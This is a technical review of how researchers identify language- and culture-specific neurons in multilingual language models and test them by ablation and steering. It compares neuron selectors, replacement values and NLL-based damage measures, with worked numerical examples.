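# Causal tests of language and culture neurons: what ablation and steering show

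## What ablation and steering are meant to show

A language neuron is a unit in a language model that a selection rule has picked out for one language, usually because it responds far more often to text in that language than to text in any other. A culture neuron is the equivalent for a culture. Ablation and steering are meant to test whether these neurons encode the language or culture, and using the names does not assume that they do.

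In ablation, researchers replace a neuron's activation with a value that carries no information about the input, often zero, and measure how much worse the model becomes. In steering, they set or raise the activation while the model generates text and check whether the output moves towards the language or culture in question. Both are causal tests, unlike recording activations, which gives only a correlation. The researchers change only the chosen neurons, so any difference in the output must come from that change.

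The practice grew out of earlier work on single neurons. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) trace that work from vision models to language models, where researchers had reported neurons for sentiment (2017), stored facts (2022) and position in the text (2023). Tang and colleagues used a selector named LAPE to identify neurons that favour one language, and found that zeroing one language's neurons mostly damaged the model's performance in that language. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues published a separate search for language-specific neurons the same year. Namazifard and Galke (2025) extended the method to culture in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, keeping the same definition of a neuron and comparing activations across six cultures as well as six languages.

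### The neuron in a gated layer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. A stack of layers updates these vectors, and the model uses the final ones to compute probabilities for the next token. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which processes each token separately. The neurons this report covers are in the feed-forward part.

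In most recent models that part is gated. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed several gated designs, and *Prox* (2026) names one of them, SwiGLU, as still the most widely adopted, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. For an input vector $x$ it computes

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \big(\text{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}$$

The three $W$s are matrices of learned weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is the function $t/(1+e^{-t})$. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. In between, it dips to about −0.28.

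The formula is easier to read one neuron at a time. Neuron $j$ has a gate weight vector, an up weight vector and an output weight vector, and it goes through these steps for each token:

- The gate weights produce the gate activation, $a_j = \text{SiLU}(x \cdot w_{\text{gate},j})$.
- The up weights produce a second number, $u_j = x \cdot w_{\text{up},j}$.
- The neuron multiplies the two, $z_j = a_j u_j$, and adds $z_j$ times its output vector to the token's vector.

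In most studies of language neurons, a neuron's "activation" means $a_j$. Tang and colleagues, for example, count a neuron as active on a token whenever $a_j$ is above zero. But the rest of the model receives only the product $z_j$, so *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes $z_j$ as the causally operative signal. A minority of studies record $z_j$, including Wu, Zhao and Chen's *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026). Below, "activation" means the gate activation unless otherwise noted.

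Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a neuron with a wide-open gate can have a strongly positive or a strongly negative product, depending on the sign of $u_j$, so it adds its output vector in one context and subtracts it in another. Two Persian sentences could therefore give the same high gate activation but push the model's predictions in opposite directions. In the models that *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* examined, the gate activation is positive about a quarter of the time, and the product is positive about half the time.

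Ablating a neuron to zero has the same effect whether the experimenter replaces $a_j$ or the product $a_j u_j$, because $a_j = 0$ makes the product zero whatever $u_j$ is. For every other replacement value, the choice matters. If an experimenter fixes $a_j$ at its average on other languages, $u_j$ still varies from token to token, so some information about the input still passes through the neuron.

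### From recordings to a Persian neuron

To record activations by language, researchers run the model over text in one language at a time and note every neuron's activation at every token. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language. From these they computed a firing rate for each neuron $j$ and language $k$:

$$r_j^k = P(a_j > 0 \mid \text{language } k)$$

LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters has about 352,000 such neurons, so the result is a table with one row per neuron and one column per language. Suppose one row has 0.62 under Persian and about 0.04 under every other language. A selector that picks out uneven rows will label this a Persian neuron.

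The model may still process Persian well without the neuron. The up value $u_j$ may be close to zero on Persian tokens, so almost nothing passes through even when the gate is open. Or the neuron may write along a direction that has little effect on later layers. Neither possibility is visible in a table of firing rates. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) states that "Activation does not imply functional necessity". Wu and colleagues make the same point about units that are highly active for a language but have no causal effect.

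Redundancy is another reason. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) provides an example from outside the multilingual literature. In this study, a simple classifier uses 9,216 neurons from BERT, an older language model, to distinguish AI-written text from human text. Ablating the 53 to 92 neurons picked out by a selector lowered the classifier's accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six text generators, because thousands of other neurons carried overlapping information. For the sixth generator, accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

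It may also be unclear what the neuron is responding to. Namazifard and Galke study English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian, and only Persian uses the Arabic script. A neuron that reacts to Arabic letters would therefore have the same profile as one that reacts to Persian. So would a neuron that reacts to Iranian place names, if Persian articles mention them more often.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

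The statement that a model "has Persian neurons" can therefore mean at least four things.

- Response: the neuron's activation differs between Persian and other languages.
- Necessity: the model needs the neuron for Persian, so that performance on Persian falls without it.
- Sufficiency: activating the neuron produces Persian where the model would otherwise have written something else.
- Encoding: the neuron carries information about Persian itself, and not about something that goes along with Persian, such as its script, its vocabulary or its usual topics.

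Recording a neuron's activity is enough to show that it responds to a language or culture. Ablation tests whether the neuron is necessary for a behavior, and steering tests whether activating it is sufficient to produce that behavior. A positive result on one test does not imply a positive result on the other. A neuron with many backups can be sufficient without being necessary. If a neuron supplies one step in a longer computation, it may be necessary even though activating it alone has no effect.

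Both terms are also used more loosely here than in logic. Ablation rarely abolishes a language. It makes predictions in that language worse, and what matters is how much worse compared with the harm to other languages. Le and Li include this comparison in their definition by looking for neurons whose removal degrades the target language more than the rest. Experimenters also usually ablate hundreds or thousands of neurons together. A set can be necessary even if the model could spare any single neuron in it, so a result about the set does not show that each neuron is necessary.

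Encoding is the hardest of the four to establish, partly because researchers disagree about when an internal state represents something. *Use and usability* (2026) describes the weakest standard, under which a state represents anything it statistically depends on, provided the dependence is not spurious, even if nothing downstream uses the state. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and recordings alone could show that a neuron represents something. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts a stricter test from Harding (2023). The activations must carry the information, the model must use it in its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent. Ablation can provide evidence of use, because removing information that the model uses should lower its performance.

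A neuron that the model uses may still represent something other than the feature a researcher attributes to it. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, illustrate the problem with apples. An experimenter shows apples to a participant, records a brain response $r$, and finds that it varies with ripeness, $s$. But in the variety used, red apples are ripe and green ones are not, so the response may track colour, $n$, instead. The experimenter can check by using a variety in which green apples can also be ripe. The mutual information $I(s;r)$ is the amount by which knowing $r$ reduces uncertainty about $s$. If the response tracks only colour, then in the original sample $I(s;r)$ is above zero, but $I(s;r \mid n)$, the same quantity with colour held fixed, is zero.

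Testing whether a neuron responds to a language or to its script requires controlled stimuli, which are texts that vary one while keeping the other the same. Comparing Persian with Arabic or Urdu varies the language, and comparing ordinary Persian with Persian in Latin letters varies the script. Ablation can't replace such texts. If the model relies on a neuron for reading Arabic letters, ablating it will hurt performance on Persian but not on Danish, just as ablating a neuron for Persian would. Steering has the same weakness, since pushing the model towards Arabic letters may also make it produce Persian words. An intervention can separate the two explanations only when the experimenter combines it with controlled stimuli, for example by ablating the neuron and then testing the model on Arabic and on Persian in Latin letters.

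### Measuring the damage

Most ablation studies measure harm by how well the model predicts ordinary text. Negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is the model's average surprise per token. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

With natural logarithms, surprise is measured in nats. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, the surprise on that token is 0.69 nats. If the probability is one tenth, the surprise is 2.30 nats. Perplexity is $e^{\text{NLL}}$, which can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing among.

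Adding to the NLL multiplies the perplexity, so a rise of 1.2 nats always multiplies it by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. The difference in perplexity, which Tang and colleagues report, therefore depends heavily on the starting point. With a rise of 1.2 nats, a language that begins at a perplexity of 5 ends near 17, an increase of about 12, while one that begins at 20 ends near 66, an increase of about 46. The second language appears to be harmed four times as much, although the NLL rose by the same amount in both. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* and Wu and colleagues avoid this distortion by reporting changes in NLL. These changes are still not perfectly comparable across languages, because the NLL is averaged per token and tokenisers cut some languages into smaller pieces than others.

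### Lesions and double dissociations

The reasoning behind ablation comes from neuroscience, where researchers have long inferred what a part of the brain does from what goes wrong after it is damaged. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* gives the usual justification that a lesion can show an element is necessary for a function, while a correlation cannot distinguish a cause from something that varies with it. The two kinds of evidence can diverge, as they do in hearing research. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, report that recordings implicate the auditory cortex in nearly all auditory behaviour, but experiments that silence it give widely varying results. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) asks what kind of language breakdown follows when a given component of a transformer fails.

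A language model is in some respects a better subject for ablation than a brain, because the experimenter can remove exactly the intended neurons and restore them afterwards, and the model does not relearn the task in the meantime, as a recovering animal may. But the choice of test is still a problem. Slonina and colleagues describe animals that must distinguish rising from falling tones after researchers inactivate their auditory cortex. They do very badly when both tones cover the same frequencies, but only slightly worse than normal when the frequencies partly overlap, because the animals can then tell the tones apart by their first and last frequencies. An ablated language model may likewise rely on easy cues in its test text, which would make the removed neurons look less important than they are.

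The opposite error is to credit a part with too specific a job. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the lesion method on a simulated 1970s chip whose workings engineers understand completely. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped every game. The other 385 mattered for some games but not others, and some of these mattered only for *Donkey Kong*. Those transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that aren't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to infer from the lesions that their job is to run *Donkey Kong*. Similarly, a neuron that matters only for Persian, among the languages tested, could be doing an equally general job that the model doesn't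 need for the other languages.

Lesion researchers guard against a simpler mistake with the double dissociation. The textbook case is damage to Broca's area, which impairs speaking more than understanding, set against damage to Wernicke's area, which impairs understanding more than speaking. For languages, the requirement is that ablating set A hurts language A more than language B, and that ablating set B hurts B more than A. Invented figures show why half of this is not enough:

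| Ablated set | Rise in Persian NLL | Rise in Danish NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Persian neurons | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Danish neurons | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Removing the Danish neurons (bottom row) also hurts Persian more than Danish, so the top row is weaker evidence for Persian neurons than it looks on its own. Persian may be the more fragile language in this model, harmed by almost any damage. Fragility could not explain the pattern if the values in the bottom row were 0.1 and 0.4.

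Some studies also add the two differences, which here gives (1.2 − 0.1) + (0.4 − 0.9) = 0.6. A positive sum means that the damage depends on which neurons are paired with which language, but the sum can be positive without a double dissociation, as it is here. Wu and colleagues, who test Chinese against English, report both the sum and the separate comparisons.

Neuropsychologists disagree about how much a genuine double dissociation proves. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* notes that the inference to independent functions traditionally rests on the assumption of modularity, that the mind consists of largely self-contained subsystems, and that this assumption has drawn extensive criticism. *Systemic neuropsychology* adds that double dissociations can arise in distributed networks with no separable modules. Language models are such networks, so a double dissociation between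 Persian and Danish neurons would show that the two sets contribute unequally to the two languages, but not that the model has a separate mechanism for each.

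## Choosing the candidate neurons

The surest way to find the neurons a language depends on would be to ablate every neuron in turn and measure the damage. For LLaMA-2 7B, that would take about 352,000 separate runs over the test text, before trying any combinations. Researchers instead give every neuron a score that takes little compute to calculate, and ablate only the neurons with the best scores. The selector is the rule that scores and picks the neurons. Any neuron it leaves out is never tested.

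### LAPE

Tang and colleagues designed LAPE (Language Activation Probability Entropy) to favour neurons that fire often for one or two languages and rarely for the others. For each neuron, it converts the firing rates $r_j^k$ in the different languages into shares that add up to 1, and takes the entropy of those shares:

$$\tilde r_j^k = \frac{r_j^k}{\sum_m r_j^m}, \qquad \text{LAPE}_j = -\sum_k \tilde r_j^k \ln \tilde r_j^k$$

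Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread. It is zero when a neuron fires for only one language. When a neuron fires equally often for all of them, it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of languages. The selection then takes two steps:

- Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.
- Pool the firing rates of all neurons in all languages and find the 95th percentile. This is the activity threshold. Assign each remaining neuron to every language in which its firing rate exceeds the threshold, and drop it if there is no such language.

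Suppose a neuron fires on 30% of Persian tokens, 2% of Danish tokens and 1% of German tokens. The rates add up to 0.33, so their shares of the total are 0.909, 0.061 and 0.030. The entropy is 0.087 + 0.170 + 0.106, or about 0.36 nats, out of a maximum of ln 3, or about 1.10. This is a low score, so the neuron is a good candidate for Persian.

A neuron with rates of 0.0030, 0.0002 and 0.0001 has the same shares and the same entropy, although it almost never fires. The activity threshold is meant to remove such neurons, and it can be strict. In LLaMA-2 70B it was 0.515, so even the neuron with a rate of 0.30 would have failed. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) also applies an activity filter before the entropy cut, so that inactive neurons don't take up places in the bottom 1%.

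Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 neurons this way in LLaMA-2 70B. Each language had roughly 5,000 to 6,000, except English, which had 836. They suggested that English needs fewer neurons because it dominates the model's training data.

Another possible explanation is that LAPE only records whether an activation is above zero. A neuron might fire on every token, with an activation of around 3 in Persian and around 0.8 in Danish and German. All three firing rates would be 1, so its entropy would be 1.10, the worst possible score, even though the activation alone would be enough to recognise Persian. LAPE also misses most neurons that fire much less often in one language than in the others. If a neuron fires on 5% of English tokens and on 60% of tokens in each of six other languages, its entropy is 1.84, close to the maximum of 1.95.

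Tang and colleagues tried replacing the firing rate with the average activation, but the resulting sets were less specific. For example, ablating the Indonesian neurons also harmed Spanish. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, kept the firing rates but subtracted a multiple of the neuron's highest rate from its entropy, which favours neurons that fire often in at least one language. They call a selected neuron language-specific if it exceeds the activity threshold in only one language, and language-related if it does so in several but not all. Their score helps identify neurons shared between languages, but it still ignores how strongly a neuron fires.

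### Neurons as language classifiers

In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) treat each neuron as a classifier. To find French neurons, they test how well a neuron's activation separates French texts from texts in five other languages. They use 500 texts per language. For each neuron, they average the activation over the tokens in each text, then rank the 3,000 texts from highest to lowest average.

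The score for the ranking is its average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. One can compute it by going down the ranking, noting at each French text what share of the texts so far are French, and averaging those shares. If two of six texts are French and they rank first and third, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. A neuron that ranks all the French texts above the rest scores 1. With 500 French texts among 3,000, a neuron that ranks texts at random scores about 0.17, and one that ranks every French text last scores about 0.09.

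Kojima and colleagues select the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest. The lowest scorers are useful because their activation is consistently lower for French than for the other languages. The score depends only on how the texts rank by activation, not on whether the activation is above zero. This method would therefore select both of the neurons that LAPE misses.

A drawback is that every language gets 2,000 neurons, whether it has many good candidates or hardly any, so the size of the set doesn't show how much of the model a language uses. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) also objects that the method doesn't determine how many neurons to take from each end of the ranking. The paper instead uses the correlation ratio, which measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation the language label accounts for. A neuron can score highly whether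 its activation rises or falls for the language, so all the neurons can be taken from the top of the ranking.

The two methods also choose from different sets of neurons. Kojima and colleagues count about 1.36 million neurons in LLaMA-2 7B, while Tang and colleagues count 352,000, so Kojima's candidates include much more than gate activations. Percentages of "all neurons" from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

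### Gradient times activation

The selectors so far use only recordings, so they may pick neurons that respond to a language but have no effect on the output. Another approach estimates the effect of ablating each neuron without ablating it. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) select culture neurons this way in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*. Le and Li also score neurons by their relevance to the output, but with a different formula.

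Let $f(a)$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer when a neuron's activation is $a$ and the input stays the same. Zeroing the neuron lowers this probability by $f(a) - f(0)$. To estimate $f(0)$ without running the model again, replace the curve $f$ with its tangent at the actual activation. This is a first-order Taylor expansion:

$$f(0) \approx f(a) + f'(a)\,(0 - a)$$

Rearranging gives

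$$f(a) - f(0) \approx a\,f'(a)$$

The estimated effect of zeroing is therefore the activation multiplied by the gradient. One forward pass gives all the activations and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so estimating the effect of every neuron takes little more compute than a single ablation. For a different replacement value $a^*$, such as the neuron's average on other languages, the estimate becomes $(a - a^*)f'(a)$. The general method is called attribution patching.

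The estimate is accurate only if the curve is nearly straight between the replacement value and the actual activation. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of $f(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, where $a$ is the neuron's activation. At an activation of 6, the probability is 0.998, and zeroing the neuron would reduce it to 0.5. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a gradient of 0.0025, so the estimated effect is 0.015 instead of 0.50. This problem is called saturation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends averaging the gradient over several points between the two values, which reduces the error but requires more passes through the model.

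*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to miss an important neuron. A neuron can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may nearly cancel. If the direct effect is +0.50 and the indirect effect is −0.45, the total is 0.05. A 10% error in the indirect effect alone can reduce the estimated total to 0.005, a tenth of the true value.

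The size of the errors varies widely in practice. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) made an early comparison of the estimates with real interventions on connections between components, and found a weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$). Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature in the later parts of the network, and correct for it by adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. This reduced the error by 56–67% for neurons recorded before the activation function, but by only 2–7% for those recorded after it. They take the small gain as a sign that the response to neurons recorded after the activation function is already nearly linear. Gate activations are also recorded after the activation function, so the estimate may work better for language neurons than for many other components.

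Even an accurate estimate of the effect of zeroing a neuron has two limits. First, it covers one neuron at a time, while experimenters usually ablate hundreds together. If two neurons are redundant, each may score close to zero even though removing both does serious harm. Second, a neuron whose activation is already close to zero on English text will score close to zero for English, because zeroing it changes little, even if the model would fail with any other activation value.

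Kramár and colleagues recommend using the scores only to decide which neurons to test first, and then intervening on the top candidates to rule out any that scored too high. They also intervene on random groups of the remaining neurons to look for important ones that scored too low.

### Comparing whole distributions

Distribution-aware selection, which *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* introduced in September 2026, goes back to recordings but uses the full range of activation values. For each neuron, the researchers build one histogram of activations per language. They then compare every pair of languages $k$ and $k'$ using the overlap coefficient, the area that the two distributions share:

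$$S_j[k,k'] = \int \min\big(p_j^k(v),\, p_j^{k'}(v)\big)\,dv$$

Here $p_j^k(v)$ is the density of activation value $v$ for neuron $j$ in language $k$. The coefficient is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common.

The neuron that fires on every token but more strongly for Persian might have these histograms, with only three bins to keep the example short:

| Language | Activation 0 to 1 | Activation 1 to 2 | Activation 2 to 4 |
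|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Danish | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| German | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The overlap of two languages is the smaller of their two numbers in each column, added up across the columns. Danish and German overlap by 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and Persian overlaps with each of them by 0.1.

The method then divides the languages into two groups that overlap as little as possible. For each possible division, it finds the largest overlap between any language in one group and any language in the other, and chooses the division where this overlap is smallest. Setting Persian apart gives 0.1, while setting Danish or German apart gives 0.9, so Persian forms its own group. The smaller group becomes the neuron's language set.

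Finally, the method keeps the neuron only if that largest overlap is below a threshold, which was 0.40 on Llama-3.1-8B. The example neuron passes, so it is a Persian neuron. A neuron with one language in its set is a single-language neuron, and one with several is a multi-language neuron. The method found 2,972 single-language and 654 multi-language neurons among the about 459,000 in Llama-3.1-8B.

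The exact measure of overlap matters little, as long as it has a fixed upper limit. Three alternative measures with such a limit selected almost the same neurons. Two measures that grow with the size of the activations selected 1.6 to 1.9 times as many neurons, and ablating them caused less specific damage.

### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

The researchers compared the method with LAPE on seven languages. They ablated each set by mean-patching, which replaces a neuron's activation with its average on the other languages, and measured the rise in NLL on held-out Wikipedia text in the language the set was selected for:

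| Language | LAPE neurons | Rise in NLL (LAPE) | Distribution-aware neurons | Rise in NLL (distribution-aware) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 0.004 | 188 | 1.466 |
| Chinese | 715 | 0.332 | 27 | 0.009 |
| French | 822 | 0.141 | 780 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 619 | 0.075 | 616 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 0.918 | 199 | 1.662 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 0.336 | 915 | 0.605 |
| Japanese | 871 | 2.169 | 247 | 1.596 |

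The on-target damage per neuron averaged 4.9 times LAPE's, and 5.4 times on a second test set, FLORES+. Moving random neurons by a comparable distance did almost no damage.

The figure of 4.9 comes from dividing each language's damage by its number of neurons and then averaging over languages, which gives a lot of weight to small sets with large effects. Dividing the average damage by the total number of neurons instead gives a ratio of about 3.3. The comparison also depends on the type of ablation. With zeroing, the average damage was 0.37 nats for the distribution-aware sets and 0.41 for LAPE's larger ones, so the new method still did more damage per neuron but no longer did more overall.

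The difference is largest for English. Ablating LAPE's 61 English neurons did no measurable damage, while ablating the 188 distribution-aware neurons raised NLL by 1.47. About 70% of those 188 have a negative average activation on English text, while the set's average on other languages is well above zero. They are mostly neurons whose activation drops on English, which is the pattern LAPE tends to miss. They also matter for steering. When the same 188 neurons were zeroed instead, NLL rose by only 0.011, because their activations on English are already close to zero. An experimenter who selected the right neurons and then zeroed them would have concluded that they don't matter for English.

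### Neurons that Chinese shares with Japanese

For Chinese, the distribution-aware method found only 27 single-language neurons, and ablating them had almost no effect. It also assigned 376 multi-language neurons to Chinese, so 93% of its Chinese neurons are shared with at least one other language, compared with 20% for French and 8% for Indonesian. Chinese shares 232 of the 376 only with Japanese, and ablating those 232 raised NLL by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese.

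Other selectors gave similar results. In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the neurons LAPE assigned to Chinese and Japanese overlapped, and that ablating either language's neurons also harmed the other. Kojima and colleagues found more overlap between Chinese and Japanese than between other pairs in LLaMA-2 7B, though not in every model they tested. All three papers suggest shared characters as an explanation. If so, some of these neurons may respond to a script rather than a language, and none of the selectors can distinguish the two.

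Sharing also makes a neuron's label depend on which other languages are tested. If the researchers had left out Japanese and kept the same threshold, the 232 neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese would have counted as specific to Chinese. Tang and colleagues did leave out Japanese when they studied BLOOM, because its developers had not trained it on Japanese.

### Selecting on the gated product

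All the results so far on Llama-3.1-8B come from neurons selected by their gate activation $a_j$. When the researchers selected neurons by the product $z_j$ instead, LAPE became much less selective. Selectivity here is the on-target damage divided by the average damage to the other languages. The researchers still ablated the gate activation, to isolate the effect of selection.

| Selector | Selectivity, selecting on the gate activation | Selectivity, selecting on the product |
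|---|---|---|
| LAPE | 22.8 | 4.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 126.0 | 13.3 |
| Distribution-aware | 273.7 | 193.9 |

The product is positive about half the time in every language, so with seven languages, each has a share of about 1/7, and the entropy is close to its maximum of 1.95 for nearly every neuron. Choosing the lowest 1% then means choosing among almost identical scores. The distribution-aware method loses less because it also compares how large the values are.

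The change in where activation is measured matters to anyone who reuses a selector. A threshold of zero is a reasonable way to define "active" for a gate, but for the product it gives only the sign of the neuron's contribution, not its size.

### Separate text for selection and testing

When a method selects the most extreme of hundreds of thousands of neurons, some will qualify by chance. If one neuron in a thousand did, Llama-3.1-8B would have about 459 false candidates, more than the entire distribution-aware set for English, Japanese or Vietnamese.

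Neurons can also be selected by accident because of the texts used. If the Persian sample happens to contain many articles about football, a neuron that responds to football may look like a Persian neuron. Ablating it would make the model worse at predicting those articles, which would seem to confirm the selection, but the effect would shrink or disappear on Persian texts about other subjects. The risk is especially high with gradient times activation, because the score estimates how much ablating a neuron would hurt predictions on the selection text, so testing on that text largely repeats the same measurement.

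Testing on new text from the same source guards against selecting neurons by chance, but not against selecting neurons that respond to features peculiar to that source. The distribution-aware study used 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia per language for selection, then tested on separate Wikipedia text and on FLORES+, a translation benchmark. FLORES+ contains the same sentences in every language, so differences in topic between languages can't explain damage there. For culture, Yamamoto and colleagues separated the data by subject, selecting neurons with questions about food, work and sport and testing them on education, family and holidays. Zhang and colleagues separated their data less. They selected neurons using answers to two mathematics benchmarks, then measured the effect of switching those neurons off on one of the two, MGSM.

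The selector's settings should also be chosen without using the test text. An experimenter who tries cuts of 1%, 2% and 5% and reports only the one that causes the most damage has used the test text for selection. The experimenter can avoid this by fixing the cut in advance, choosing it on a third set of texts, or reporting the results for all the cuts.

### When a selector finds nothing

When a selector returns few neurons for a language, or neurons whose ablation does no damage, researchers may conclude that the language has no neurons of its own. On Llama-3.1-8B, that conclusion would have been wrong for English with LAPE, and misleading for Chinese with the distribution-aware method if the researchers had looked only at single-language neurons. Tang and colleagues' suggestion that English requires fewer neurons has the same weakness, because LAPE would also return a low count if many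 English neurons stopped firing on English text or fired in all languages at different strengths.

Researchers can test a selector by building artificial neurons with known patterns, such as always firing but more strongly for one language, and seeing which ones it picks. They can also run a second selector that relies on a different property, then ablate the neurons that only one of the two selected. In the distribution-aware study, ablating the 1,983 neurons that only the new method selected raised on-target NLL by 0.295 on average, compared with 0.265 for the 989 that both methods selected. Ablating the 3,598 that only LAPE selected raised it by 0.103, so the new method also misses neurons that the model uses.

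## Switching the neurons off

To ablate a set of candidate neurons, the experimenter runs the model on test text, overwrites the neurons' activations at every token, and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. The layers above still receive a value from each neuron, so the experimenter has to choose a replacement. This choice can change the result. The English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, seemed unimportant when zeroed but not when mean-patched.

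### Replacement values

Experimenters mostly choose among five options:

- Zero, so that the neuron adds nothing to the token's vector.
- The neuron's overall mean, across text in all the languages of the study.
- Its mean on the other languages, as in mean-patching. A variant uses the mean of one chosen language, for example by swapping a neuron's Hindi and English means.
- Its value on another input, such as a Danish sentence in place of a Persian one.
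- The constant that does the least harm, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024 as optimal ablation.

Suppose a neuron averages 2.0 on Persian and 1.2 on each of six other languages. With equal amounts of text per language, its overall mean is (2.0 + 6 × 1.2)/7, or about 1.31. The first four options change its activation by these amounts:

| Replacement | Average change on Persian | Average change on other languages |
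|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Overall mean | −0.69 | +0.11 |
| Mean on other languages | −0.8 | 0 |
| Value from a non-Persian input | −0.8 | 0 |

Only 0.8 of the neuron's activation distinguishes Persian. The other 1.2 is present in every language and may do something general, such as help with punctuation. Zeroing removes both parts. If every unit of lost activation raised the loss by 0.1 nats, zeroing would raise it by 0.20 nats on Persian and 0.12 on the other languages, and the neuron would look only slightly selective. Mean-patching would raise the loss by 0.08 nats on Persian and leave it unchanged on the other languages.

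Mean-patching can still harm the other languages, because it also holds the neuron's activation constant. If the activation varies between 0 and 2.4 within Danish text, fixing it at 1.2 leaves the Danish average unchanged but removes any information the variation carried to later layers. The mean may also be a value the neuron rarely or never takes. For example, a neuron that is always at either 0 or 4 can have a mean of 2. Using the neuron's activation on another input avoids that problem, but this value depends on the input chosen, so the experimenter has to average the results over many inputs.

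The overall mean depends on the mix of languages in the study. With only Persian and Danish, the mean would be 1.6 instead of 1.31, and replacing the activation with it would lower the activation on Persian by only 0.4.

For the last option, the experimenter searches for the constant

$$c^* = \arg\min_c \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{NLL of the model with } a_j = c\big]$$

The search finds the constant that does the least harm on the text it uses, so any remaining damage on that text comes from losing the neuron's variation, not from a poor choice of value. The constant depends on which text is used. A search on Persian alone might return a value near 2.0, which leaves the Persian signal in place, whereas a search over all the languages has to find one value for all of them.

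### When zero is a natural value

Zero is an ordinary value for many gate activations because SiLU keeps a closed gate close to zero. If a neuron's gate is open on Persian and closed on other languages, zeroing it on Persian text gives the later layers roughly what they receive from it on Danish text, for example. But if the gate is always open, with activations around 3 on Persian and 0.8 elsewhere, the later layers never receive a zero from it in normal use.

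*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares zeroing with mean-patching on the same sets of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The table leaves out Chinese, for which neither method had much effect when applied to its 27 neurons.

| Language | Mean activation on that language | Mean on the others | Rise in NLL, zeroing | Rise in NLL, mean-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
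| English | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| French | 1.13 | −0.03 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 1.17 | −0.01 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 1.08 | −0.02 | 0.881 | 1.662 |
| Indonesian | 1.05 | −0.04 | 0.419 | 0.605 |
| Japanese | 1.07 | −0.04 | 0.834 | 1.596 |

The gap between mean-patching and zeroing is widest for English, because those neurons are already near zero on English text. Mean-patching did four times as much damage as zeroing for French and eleven times as much for Spanish. These gaps are harder to explain, because the French and Spanish neurons average almost exactly zero on the other languages, so the two replacements should be nearly the same. The averages may hide a few unusual neurons. About 1% of the French set and 2% of the Spanish set, or roughly 8 and 12 neurons, have a negative average on their own language. If these neurons are strongly active on other languages,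 mean-patching switches them on and zeroing does not. Ablating them separately would show whether they account for the difference.

### States the network never meets

Replacement values that are each ordinary for their own neuron can still form an unusual combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with a geometric example. Suppose the activations of two neurons, plotted against each other, always fall within a circle of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first neuron's value from one input with the second neuron's value from the other can give (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

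Mean-patching several hundred neurons may put the model in a state that no real text produces, because the patched neurons hold values typical of other languages while all the others respond to Persian text. Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention moved trained models' internal states away from their natural distribution, though none of the three was neuron ablation.

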